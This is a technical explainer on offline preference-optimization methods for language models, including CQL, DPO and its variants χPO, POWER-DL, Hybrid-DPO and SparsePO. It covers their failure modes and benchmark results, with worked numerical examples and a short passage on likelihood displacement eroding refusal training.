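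Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the choice of actions open and lowers the estimates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the usual loss:

α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the data's actions).

With a suitable α, the estimated value of the policy is then a lower bound on its true value. At a given state, the gradient of the penalty with respect to Q(s, a) is α(π(a|s) − μ(a|s)). The penalty therefore lowers the value of actions that the policy takes more often than μ did and raises the value of those it takes less often. The ordinary loss keeps the values of recorded actions near what the data support, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of unrecorded ones. However, the review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that CQL tends to underestimate values excessively.

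### The same rules for tokens

All three methods can be turned into rules for tokens, and all three need μ. In the medicine example, the model that wrote the answer gave "not" a probability of 0.8, while the reference policy gave it 0.02. Suppose that the reference's likeliest word at that point has a probability of 0.7. The table shows how each rule would treat "not", first with μ and then with π_ref in its place:

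| Rule | With μ | With π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ, τ = 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, allowed | 0.02 / 0.7 = 0.03, barred |
| BEAR, ε = 0.05 | 0.8, allowed | 0.02, barred |
| CQL at the start, π_θ = 0.02 | 0.02 − 0.8 = −0.78, value rises | 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, no change |
| CQL later, π_θ = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, value rises | 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58, value falls |

A support constraint is meant to bar actions for which there is no evidence. Replacing μ with π_ref makes it also block learning from actions that are in the data but unlikely under π_ref. There is some evidence for "not", because the word is in the data and a judge preferred the answer that contained it. With π_ref, CQL would even lower the word's value once the model had learned to use it.

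Token weights of any kind are also poorly suited to enforcing a support constraint. A token weight multiplies the log-ratio of a token that appears in the data, so μ must have given that token some probability. A support constraint is mainly meant to exclude tokens that are missing from the data, and no token weight applies to those. To enforce the constraint, a developer would have to block those tokens during generation or penalize them in text that the trained policy generates.

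### What is left without bootstrapping

DPO's training targets are the judge's verdicts, which stay fixed, so a wrong estimate for one answer never becomes the target for another, as it can in Q-learning. Its loss also doesn't take a maximum over answers outside the dataset.

The loss depends only on the answers in the data, and within each pair only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the reward of unseen answers is left to extrapolation. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, if the answers in the data become less probable in total, other answers must become more probable, and the loss does not determine which.

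*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can shift much of the probability to an answer missing from the data, even when the reference policy generated the data. In its example, there are three possible answers, and the reference policy generates only y₁ and y₂. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of these two almost perfectly, with both too low by a small amount e. The trained policy then gives each of them its ideal probability times exp(−e/β), and the remaining 1 − exp(−e/β) goes to y₃, which never appears in the data. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, y₃ gets 9.5% of the probability. With β = 0.01, it gets 63%. The DPO loss does not penalize this, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards, where the equal errors cancel.

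The reference gives y₃ a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from the reference is infinite. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. The argument also shows only that such a policy fits the data, not that training would produce it.

Song and colleagues also proved that if no policy under consideration gives any answer more than C times its reference probability, the shortfall of DPO is at most proportional to C times the typical error in the learned rewards. This guarantee is weak for long texts because C can be enormous. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so a policy that always gave that answer would require a C of about 10³⁰.

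The older method, with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, needs a weaker condition. It measures the KL penalty on answers that the trained policy generates, so a drift towards y₃ is penalized as soon as it happens. DPO keeps the policy close to the reference only on the answers in the data. Song and colleagues proposed HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on freshly generated answers to the DPO loss. These answers need no labels, but generating them during training means the method is no longer fully offline. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from the reference was 69 under DPO and 49 under HyPO, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

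Extrapolation can also help. In another example by Song and colleagues, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the data contain only the first two answers, and the judge prefers the second. Training raises the weight of the second feature relative to the first, which favors the third answer most. Once the second weight exceeds the first by 2, the answers' probabilities have moved from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both answers in the data become less likely, which is the right outcome if the third answer is the best.

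### Where the lost probability goes

In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of chosen answers as well as rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt with answers of one token each, and found it there too. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, at the point of the largest drop:

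| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

The change in the top row is harmless, since the meaning stays the same. In the other two rows, the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

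Razin and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the model. Each token has an output vector, and the token's logit measures how well that vector matches the model's current hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and "No" is preferred to "Never". The difference is −1 − (−2) = 1. Moving the hidden state by 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" also becomes more likely.

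Token weights change the size and direction of this step. Suppose the reference gives "No" a probability of 0.85, "Yes" 0.10 and "Never" 0.05. With weights equal to π_ref, the step of 1 becomes −0.07. This stops the rise of "Yes", but "Never" now gains more than "No", so the model moves slightly against the preference it should learn. With weights of 1 − π_ref, the step is 1.07, and the displacement is slightly worse than without weights. A model with thousands of dimensions won't behave exactly like this, but the example shows that a weight can suppress displacement by keeping the model from learning the preference.

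The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred answers, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They also developed a score that identifies the pairs most responsible. Write H_w for the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen answer and H_l for the sum over the rejected one. The score is

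(inner product of H_w and H_l) − (squared length of H_w),

and a higher score means more similar answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and did so more effectively than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of chosen answers.

Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fall sharply on test data too.

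### A stronger penalty, if the reference wrote the data

One response is to penalize departures from the reference more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. Suppose a policy takes an action half the time, while the reference takes it 2% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.3 and the Pearson χ² divergence, the sum of (π − π_ref)² / π_ref, is 12. If the reference takes it only 0.02% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 3.6 and the χ² divergence to about 1,250.

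This is CQL in another form. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the gap between CQL's estimate and the true value is the χ² divergence between the trained policy and μ, if there is no approximation error. Both methods therefore penalize a policy more when its favored actions are rarer in the data.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z, where z = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), with z + log z, and clips the resulting difference between the two answers. The added z multiplies the gradient contribution of every token in an answer by 1 + z. This factor is the same for all tokens in that answer, so χPO doesn't weight some of them more than others.

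χPO's penalty limits how far a reward can move the policy away from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's reference probability by up to exp(1/β), or about 22,000. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is about 1 + 1/β, or 11.

The guarantee of χPO uses a coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over answers that the policy π would give. Take the earlier example in which the data contain answer A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the policy of interest gives each half the time. The coefficient is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.8. Ten answers divided by 2.8 gives 3.6, the effective sample size calculated before, so the coefficient is the factor by which a mismatch shrinks the data. Huang and colleagues proved that χPO can compete with any policy π*, with a shortfall that grows like

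√(coverage coefficient of π* / number of pairs).

The data need to cover only π* well, whereas the guarantee for DPO also depends on how well they cover the worst of the other policies DPO might have learned.

The proof assumes that both answers in every pair came from π_ref. Under that assumption, the coefficient measures how well the data cover π*. If the answers came from some other model μ, the coefficient still measures the distance from π* to π_ref, but no longer measures how well the data cover π*.

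### One unlucky comparison

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. Preference training has to deal with the gap between the starting model and the data, as well as the usual gap between the trained policy and the data. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed a small problem for each gap using three-armed bandits, in which the policy chooses among three options with different rewards and no further consequences. In both problems, the policy has a score θ between 0 and 1 for each arm and picks arms with probabilities proportional to exp(θ).

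In the first problem, a poor arm looks good by chance. Arm 1 is worth 1, and arms 2 and 3 are worth 0. The starting policy picks each arm a third of the time. Of N comparisons, nearly all are between arms 1 and 2, and each comparison has only a 1/N chance of being between arms 1 and 3.

With these odds, the probability that the dataset contains exactly one comparison of arms 1 and 3 is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worthless arm 3 wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The probability that both happen is at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 9.9%.

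To make the task easier, Rashidinejad and Tian give the algorithm the correct scores of arms 1 and 2, which are 1 and 0. Only θ₃ is left to learn, and the single comparison is the only evidence about it. The part of the DPO loss that depends on θ₃ is

−log σ( β (θ₃ − its starting value) ),

which falls as θ₃ rises, so training pushes θ₃ to its maximum of 1. The best available policy picks arm 1 with a probability of e/(2 + e) = 0.576. The trained policy picks it with a probability of e/(1 + 2e) = 0.422. The loss in expected reward is 0.154, just above the constant of 0.15 in their proposition.

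In the second problem, a good option looks bad. Arm 3 is now worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The starting policy is already the best available and picks arm 3 with a probability of 0.576. Arm 3 again appears in only one comparison and loses it by bad luck. DPO lowers θ₃ from 1 to 0, so the policy picks all three arms equally often and the expected reward falls by 0.243. The proposition gives a constant of only 0.1 because it also covers other methods, and one of them, IPO, does less damage at some settings. The probability is again at least 0.099.

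The results hold for every N from 2 or 3 upwards, but the problem changes with N so that arm 3 always has about one comparison. If arm 3's share of the comparisons stayed fixed, more data would help, because its record would eventually settle near the truth. Preference data are probably closer to the first situation, since a larger dataset usually brings new prompts and answers instead of more verdicts on the old ones.

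### Why closeness does not help

The penalty for leaving the reference does not necessarily prevent both failures. In the first problem, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.12 for the best policy and 0.08 for the bad one that DPO learns. A limit of 0.1 would therefore rule out the best policy and allow the bad one.

A higher β doesn't stop the margin from growing either. At any positive β, a larger margin still lowers the loss on a pair with a single verdict, so only the limit on θ₃ stops the growth.

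In the second problem, leaving the policy unchanged would have been ideal, but DPO has no separate term that does this. It measures closeness through the log-ratios of the answers in the data, and the only data on arm 3 count against it. A general penalty strong enough to protect arm 3 would also slow learning about arms 1 and 2, where evidence is plentiful.

Both failures come from having too few comparisons. The reference's probabilities contain no information about how many comparisons there are, so token weights computed from them don't either. In both problems the reference treats arms 1 and 2 alike, so they get equal weights. For any positive weight on arm 3, the loss still pushes θ₃ to 1 in the first problem and to 0 in the second, and the weight affects only how fast this happens.

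χPO is no exception. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that it fails in the second problem for β up to 1, and in a variant of the first for β up to ⅓. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, because here the data did not come from the reference. In the variant, the reference would pick arm 3 about 16% of the time, while the data hardly contain it.

### Learning less from rare comparisons

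Rashidinejad and Tian propose a remedy for each failure and combine them in a method called POWER-DL. POWER prepares for an unfavorable reward function that would still fit the comparisons. In its practical form, with |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l| + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l| ] ) − ηβ log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w|.

This loss does not use the reference policy, and it gives every token of an answer the same weight, 1/|y|. The last term, with strength η, directly raises the probability of chosen answers. In the first bandit problem, arms 1 and 2 win almost every comparison, so this term penalizes any increase in θ₃, which would take probability from them. With 1,000 comparisons, an η of 0.005 is enough for POWER to find the best policy. In the second problem, the term does not help because the arms that win often are the worthless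 ones, and POWER still loses more than 0.2.

"DL" stands for dynamic labels, which address the second problem. Each comparison starts with a label of 1, so training initially treats the verdict as fully reliable. The label then moves at a rate γ towards the value at which the pair would stop affecting the model. For a pair with a unanimous record, that value is the model's current probability for the winner. If the pair is rare, the label reaches that value before the model has changed much, whereas a common pair changes the model first.

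The update equations show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the learning rate is 1, γ is 0.01, and the data contain two pairs in which the same response always wins. If the model starts with no preference within either pair, it ends up preferring the winner 94% of the time in a pair that makes up half the data, but only 51% of the time in a pair that makes up a thousandth of it. The starting model therefore keeps its influence only where there is little data, even if training on the common pairs moves the policy far from it.

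In text, almost every pair of answers occurs only once, so the frequencies in this theory have no direct equivalent. A pair may still act like a common one if many other pairs push the shared parameters in the same direction, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on Llama-3-8B models, with data from existing datasets and with answers that the starting model wrote. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, including those for SimPO, an earlier method that also averages over tokens and has no reference in its loss, but lacks POWER's extra term and the dynamic labels.

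| Starting model and data | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base fine-tune, existing HelpSteer2 data | 18.5% | 11.1% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Base fine-tune, existing UltraFeedback data | 22.5% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Instruct model, own answers to HelpSteer2 prompts | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Instruct model, own answers to UltraFeedback prompts | 44.2% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

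χPO does about as well as DPO, or slightly better, when the starting model wrote the answers, and seven to nine points worse on the existing datasets. This is what its assumption about the data would lead us to expect, although the starting models differ as well.

POWER-DL beats DPO in every row, by 13.0 points in the first and by 4.5 to 6.3 in the others. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, its largest lead over DPO is 11.5 points. However, χPO scores one point higher than POWER-DL there in the setting that uses the model's own answers to HelpSteer2 prompts. POWER-DL also maintains or improves performance on other tests, including school mathematics, where some methods make the starting model considerably worse.

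It is harder to say how much of this comes from protection against thin data. SimPO has neither safeguard and, by the same proofs, is subject to both failures, yet it accounts for 6.8 of the 13.0 points in the first row. The effect of the dynamic labels is easier to isolate, because POWER is the same method without them. They add 2.0 and 3.3 points on the existing datasets and 3.6 and 2.0 on the model's own answers. The gain is consistent, but it is no larger on data from other models, where the theory implies the danger is greater.

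## How plain DPO lets the reference weight each pair

Plain DPO doesn't explicitly weight pairs, but the reference policy influences how much each pair contributes to training and when that contribution fades.

### One number per pair

Write Δ_θ for the trained policy's margin, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), and Δ_ref for the same margin under the reference. A negative margin means that the model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Rearranging the terms of the DPO loss gives

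L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ).

The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and Δ_ref is a constant, so the gradient is

∇L = −β × σ( −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ) × ∇Δ_θ.

All tokens in a pair share the σ factor. The reference does not appear in ∇Δ_θ, so it affects training only through this factor. Two references could assign different probabilities to every token and still produce the same trained model, as long as Δ_ref was the same for each pair.

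DPO needs only the probability of each whole answer, so the reference can divide text into different tokens than the model being trained. This helps explain how Liu and colleagues could use Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference for Tulu 2 7B, which has different tokens. It worked slightly better than using Tulu 2 itself. To take token weights from such a reference, a developer would first have to match up the tokens.

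At the first step the factor is ½ for every pair. After that it depends on how far the policy's margin has moved from the reference's, not on which answer is more probable. For example, if Δ_ref is −3 for one pair, the reference gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the chosen one. If Δ_ref is +3 for a second pair, the chosen answer is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. With β = 1, both factors fall from 0.5 to σ(−2) = 0.119 once the policy's margin on each pair has risen by 2. The policy ranked the second pair correctly from the start, but in the first pair Δ_θ is now −1, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

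### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). (They shorten the name to HyPO, but it has nothing to do with the HyPO of Song and colleagues.) A reference that prefers the rejected answer then counts as neutral, and the loss for all other pairs stays as it was. For the pair with Δ_ref = −3 and β = 1, the factors are:

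| Policy margin Δ_θ | More probable answer | DPO factor | Hybrid-DPO factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | rejected, 20 times | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −1 | rejected, 2.7 times | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | neither | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 2 | chosen, 7.4 times | 0.007 | 0.119 |

DPO slows down on such a pair but never quite stops. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives how the margin changes during training for a single pair in isolation. If u = exp(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), then u + log u grows at a constant rate, so the margin eventually grows only with the logarithm of training time. By this formula, with β = 1, DPO takes 5.6 times as long as Hybrid-DPO to raise the margin from −3 to 0, and 2,000 times as long to raise it from −10 to 0. In real training, pairs share parameters, so progress on other pairs can speed this up or set it back.

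The slowdown depends on β times Δ_ref, so it is much smaller at the low β that works best in practice. With β = 0.01, the DPO factor at Δ_θ = −1 is 0.495 and the Hybrid-DPO factor is 0.502. At this β, Δ_ref would have to be −300 for the slowdown to be as severe as in the table.

Large margins occur because the margin is the difference between two sums over whole answers. If the typical token has a probability of 0.4, each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.92. A chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of about −92, regardless of its quality. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-DPO* that the shorter answer in an UltraFeedback pair is on average little more than half as long as the longer one.

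### How often the reference prefers the rejected answer

Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three references built on Llama-3-8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on conversations, and that version after further training with SimPO. The SimPO model, the strongest of the three, gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs, and the other two did so more often.

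Liu and colleagues found a similar result in 2024. Their two starting models, both fine-tuned on conversations or instructions, gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 44% of validation pairs. Neither study adjusted these margins for length, so they partly reflect which answer was longer.

DPO often doesn't change which response in a pair the policy finds more likely. In the Mistral 7B run with β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly after training, but the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, up from 43.5%. With β = 0.01, the figures were 75% and 60.5%. This fits the gradient factor, which can remove most of a pair's influence once its margin has improved enough, even if the margin is still negative.

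### What the one-line change achieves

In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using identical settings, including β = 0.01. The chosen answer was more probable in 60.4% of held-out pairs with Hybrid-DPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.8% with Hybrid-DPO and 24.3% with DPO. Adding a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of chosen answers brought the win rate to only 26.1%.

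Their main results come from a fuller version, which also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and demands an extra margin of 10 on every pair. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval: DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base fine-tune | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 25.2% |
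| Llama-3-8B, base fine-tune | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 35.2% |

In the ablations, about half of the improvement over DPO comes from the one-line change. The full version leads DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over the two Llama models and both AlpacaEval scores (with and without length control). Removing the extra margin reduces that lead by 1.5 points, removing the better reference reduces it by 4.1, and removing both reduces it by 4.2, which leaves 4.7 points from the one-line change. The exact threshold matters little, as results were stable for values around 0.

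Despite its gains elsewhere, the full version scored lower than DPO on a school mathematics test in three of the four settings. The largest gap was on the Llama base fine-tune (49.7% against 54.7%).

### The case for keeping the reference

Premature satisfaction is a fault if the goal is to make every chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. But DPO comes from an objective with a different goal, which is high reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The best policy under that objective has the margin

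Δ_θ = Δ_ref + (reward of y_w − reward of y_l) / β.

Suppose the reward gap is 2, so that judges prefer y_w 88% of the time. With β = 1 and Δ_ref = −3, the best margin is −1, which is the policy's margin in the example. If the data contained many verdicts on this pair in those proportions, the DPO gradient at that margin would be zero. The 88% of verdicts for y_w would each have a weight of 0.12, and the 12% against it would each have a weight of 0.88 in the opposite direction, so they would cancel.

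With the same verdicts, Hybrid-DPO would settle at a margin of about 1.9, so it solves a different problem, in which the reference counts only when it agrees with the label. Most pairs in real datasets have a single verdict, so we can't tell whether 88% of judges would agree with it or nearly all would.

The reference may also rank a pair correctly when the label is wrong. DPO then learns less from the bad label as the policy moves away from the reference. In the worked example, Hybrid-DPO would push towards the wrong answer six times as hard as DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise in this way.

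Removing the reference altogether also risks making answers worse. Liu and colleagues deleted it from the loss and compared the result with DPO, using the best β for each (100 without the reference, 0.01 for DPO). Without the reference, Mistral 7B ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly by its own probabilities, against 60.5% with DPO. But its AlpacaEval score was lower, at 12.8 against 16.3, and its answers were twice as long. A model can evidently rank more pairs correctly without writing better answers, so the higher agreement rate of Hybrid-DPO is weak evidence on its own, and the win rates are better evidence.

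SimPO, which uses no reference, avoids much of this trouble, partly because it divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. Xu and colleagues found that it scored 25 points higher than DPO at ranking pairs on one model's mathematics data. After training on UltraFeedback, it led DPO by only 0.3 to 2.0 points across three models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

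### Changing the reference instead

Another option is to keep the loss and choose a different reference. Liu and colleagues found that using the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference raised Mistral 7B's score from 16.3 to 20.3. With the same reference, Tulu 2 7B scored 7.9, below the 8.5 it had before any preference training. They suspect the reference has to resemble the model being trained.

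*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) concluded that the choice of reference model hardly matters. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against seven references and compared the reference's role to the penalty in ridge regression, which keeps a model's coefficients from becoming extreme but doesn't supply the useful information. However, they used only 5,000 training pairs and measured how well the model ranked answers, not how well it wrote them.

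In Pre-DPO, Pan and colleagues first train the model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO. They then train the original model again on the same data, using the result of the first run as the reference. The factors now differ from ½ at the first step. With β = 1, a pair whose margin rose from −3 to 1 in the first run starts with a factor of 0.98, while a pair whose margin fell from −3 to −5 starts with 0.12. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned well, even if their labels are wrong.

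Pre-DPO raised length-controlled win rates by an average of 2.5 points over DPO and SimPO. Longer training does not explain the gain, since Pre-DPO reached 39.3% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while DPO reached 36.3% after one pass through the data and 35.2% after two. The gain was less consistent when Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into two halves. With a reference trained on the same half as the policy, it was 2.3 points on one half and 0.2 on the other.

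In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) present TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. It either copies the current policy into the reference at fixed intervals or blends a share of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step. If a copy happens when the example pair has reached a margin of −1, the pair's factor jumps from 0.119 back to 0.5. The researchers suggest that a small factor also flattens the loss, which makes it hard for training to reverse an early fall in the probability of chosen answers.

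On the Llama-3-8B base fine-tune, copying raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%. The 18.2% DPO figure came from an earlier paper, but Yuan and colleagues found a similar gain with their own baseline, from 24.3% to 31.8%. But TR-DPO does not always help. On a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the blended version lost to plain DPO more often than it won, in both dialogue and summarization.

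TR-DPO keeps pulling the factors back towards ½, while Pre-DPO spreads them out from the start. Both usually beat DPO, so the benefit can't come simply from making the weights more even or less even. In both methods, the starting model's margin no longer determines when a pair loses its influence.

### Extreme changes at single tokens

All these methods still give every token in a pair the same factor, but tokens can still change by different amounts. Liu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B before and after DPO and averaged the change in log-probability for each token in its vocabulary. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, but a small number changed far more than the rest. Among those that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model writes to finish its answer, fell the most. It fell further at lower β, and the answers generally became longer.

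The DPO loss depends only on the sum of each answer's token log-ratios, so it doesn't control how a change is spread across the tokens. Suppose a rejected answer has 300 tokens and a total log-ratio of −15. Each token could have become 5% less likely, or the end-of-text token alone could have become three million times less likely. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model may have trouble ending its answers.

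A low token weight on the end-of-sequence token would not reliably prevent this either, since updates made for other tokens can still move it.

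## Weights read from the starting model: SparsePO and GAW-PO

SparsePO, GAW-PO and AttentionPO are meant to control how a change spreads over an answer's tokens, using weights taken from the starting model. These methods don't need μ's probabilities, so a developer can apply them to any preference dataset, including one that unrelated models wrote.

### Two masks from the reference's activations

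A mask, in SparsePO, is a set of token weights. Christopoulou and colleagues compute it in two ways, both from the frozen reference policy.

The simpler way, called MaPO, needs no training. Each of the reference's feed-forward, attention and residual components produces a vector of activations at every token of an answer. MaPO averages each vector to a single number, subtracts the component's mean over the answer, divides by its standard deviation, and then averages over all the components. A token gets a high weight if the reference's activations are higher there than in the rest of the answer. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels would not change the weights, because MaPO doesn't use the judge's verdict to compute them.

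Standardized numbers average zero, so some are negative, and a negative weight would reverse the direction of training for its token. The derivation assumes masks between 0 and 1, but the 2024 paper doesn't describe a step that brings MaPO's values into this range.

The learned version attaches a small trainable layer to each layer of the reference. It takes the hidden state h at a token and outputs

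max(0, h · w + b),

where w and b are learned. A final trainable layer combines these outputs into one number per token and again sets negative values to zero, so many tokens can end up with a mask of exactly zero. The small layers train together with the policy, on the same loss. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate layers for chosen and rejected answers, but these overfitted, so both kinds of answer now share one set.

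The learned mask therefore depends on training as well as on the reference. If we ignore a KL term discussed below, the gradient raises the mask of a chosen token when its log-ratio is positive and lowers it when the log-ratio is negative. For rejected tokens it does the opposite. Weight accumulates on tokens already moving in the intended direction. This may be a reasonable way to find the tokens that matter, but when a chosen token is losing probability, as in likelihood displacement, training can reduce the loss by shrinking the token's mask instead of raising its probability.

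### How a mask changes the price of departure

Where DPO has a single price β for departing from the reference, SparsePO sets a separate one at each position, β times the mask m. The best policy at a given prefix is then

π*(token) = π_ref(token) × exp( Q(token) / (βm) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and Q is the reward expected after writing the token if the reference policy finishes the answer.

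In the medicine example, suppose the next word can only be "not", with a reference probability of 0.02, or one alternative, with a probability of 0.98. Suppose also that Q is 0.1 higher for "not" than for the alternative, and that β = 0.1.

| Mask m | Factor on the odds of "not" | Best probability of "not" | Multiplier βm on its log-ratio in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
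| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from solving the same formula for Q, which gives βm times the token's log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every possible next token. The loss uses this product, so a small mask also shrinks the token's gradient.

A small mask therefore lets the policy move far from the reference for a slight advantage, while the loss provides little evidence on whether that advantage is real. Errors in Q are amplified as much as true differences. If the lead of 0.1 were an error, it would raise "not" from 2% to 5% with a mask of 1, but to near certainty with a mask of 0.1. The weaker penalty also applies to every possible token at that position, including tokens missing from the data, which a support constraint would rule out.

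Christopoulou and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage. They argue that only the few tokens that carry the preference need to stay close to the reference, and that letting the others vary should make answers more diverse. This works if a low mask marks positions where the choice of word hardly matters. But if the reference's activations at "not" are unremarkable, the word that decides the comparison gets a low mask, and therefore a weak training signal and only a small penalty for moving away from the reference.

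### What holds a masked token in place

The formula for the best policy breaks down at m = 0, and the derivation rules this case out by assuming that every mask exceeds some small positive number. The learned mask can nevertheless be exactly zero. To see what happens then, write K_t for the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference over the next token at position t. With a single mask, the full SparsePO loss is

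−log σ( β Σ m_t (ℓ_t − K_t) over the chosen answer − β Σ m_t (ℓ_t − K_t) over the rejected answer ).

A token with m_t = 0 drops out of the loss, so nothing in the loss ties it to the reference. Its probability starts at the reference value and changes only when updates for other tokens change the parameters they share. With a low learning rate and a short run, it may stay close to that value. But the end-of-sequence token in Liu and colleagues' experiments shows how far a single token's probability can move when the loss does not control it individually.

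Another variant of SparsePO learns separate masks for ℓ_t and K_t, so a token can lose its reward signal and keep its KL term. This helps only in part, because the loss falls when K_t decreases on chosen answers or increases on rejected ones. The 2024 derivation also has a sign error here. It should use the average log-ratio under the reference, which can't be positive, but it uses K_t, which can't be negative. With the correct sign, the term would hold the model close to the reference on rejected answers and push it away on chosen ones, so neither version anchors the model on both.

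Some evidence suggests that the probabilities of masked tokens change little during training. In the sentiment experiment described next, a high β led to sparse masks, and the divergence per token remained low. However, those models learned very little, so few updates could have changed the masked tokens' probabilities. A run in which a minority of tokens receive strong updates would be a harder test.

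### Movie reviews, dialogue and code

For the sentiment experiment, Christopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on movie reviews and had it write two completions for the first few words of each review. A sentiment classifier labeled the more positive completion as chosen. They trained with values of β from 0.01 to 20 and, every 100 steps, measured the positivity of new completions (the reward) and their KL divergence from the reference. These measurements show how much reward each method obtains at a given divergence.

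MaPO had the best trade-off at moderate divergence, with higher rewards than DPO and about the same rewards as SimPO. The learned masks allowed a much wider range of divergence. Rewards matched MaPO's with separate masks and were slightly lower with a single mask.

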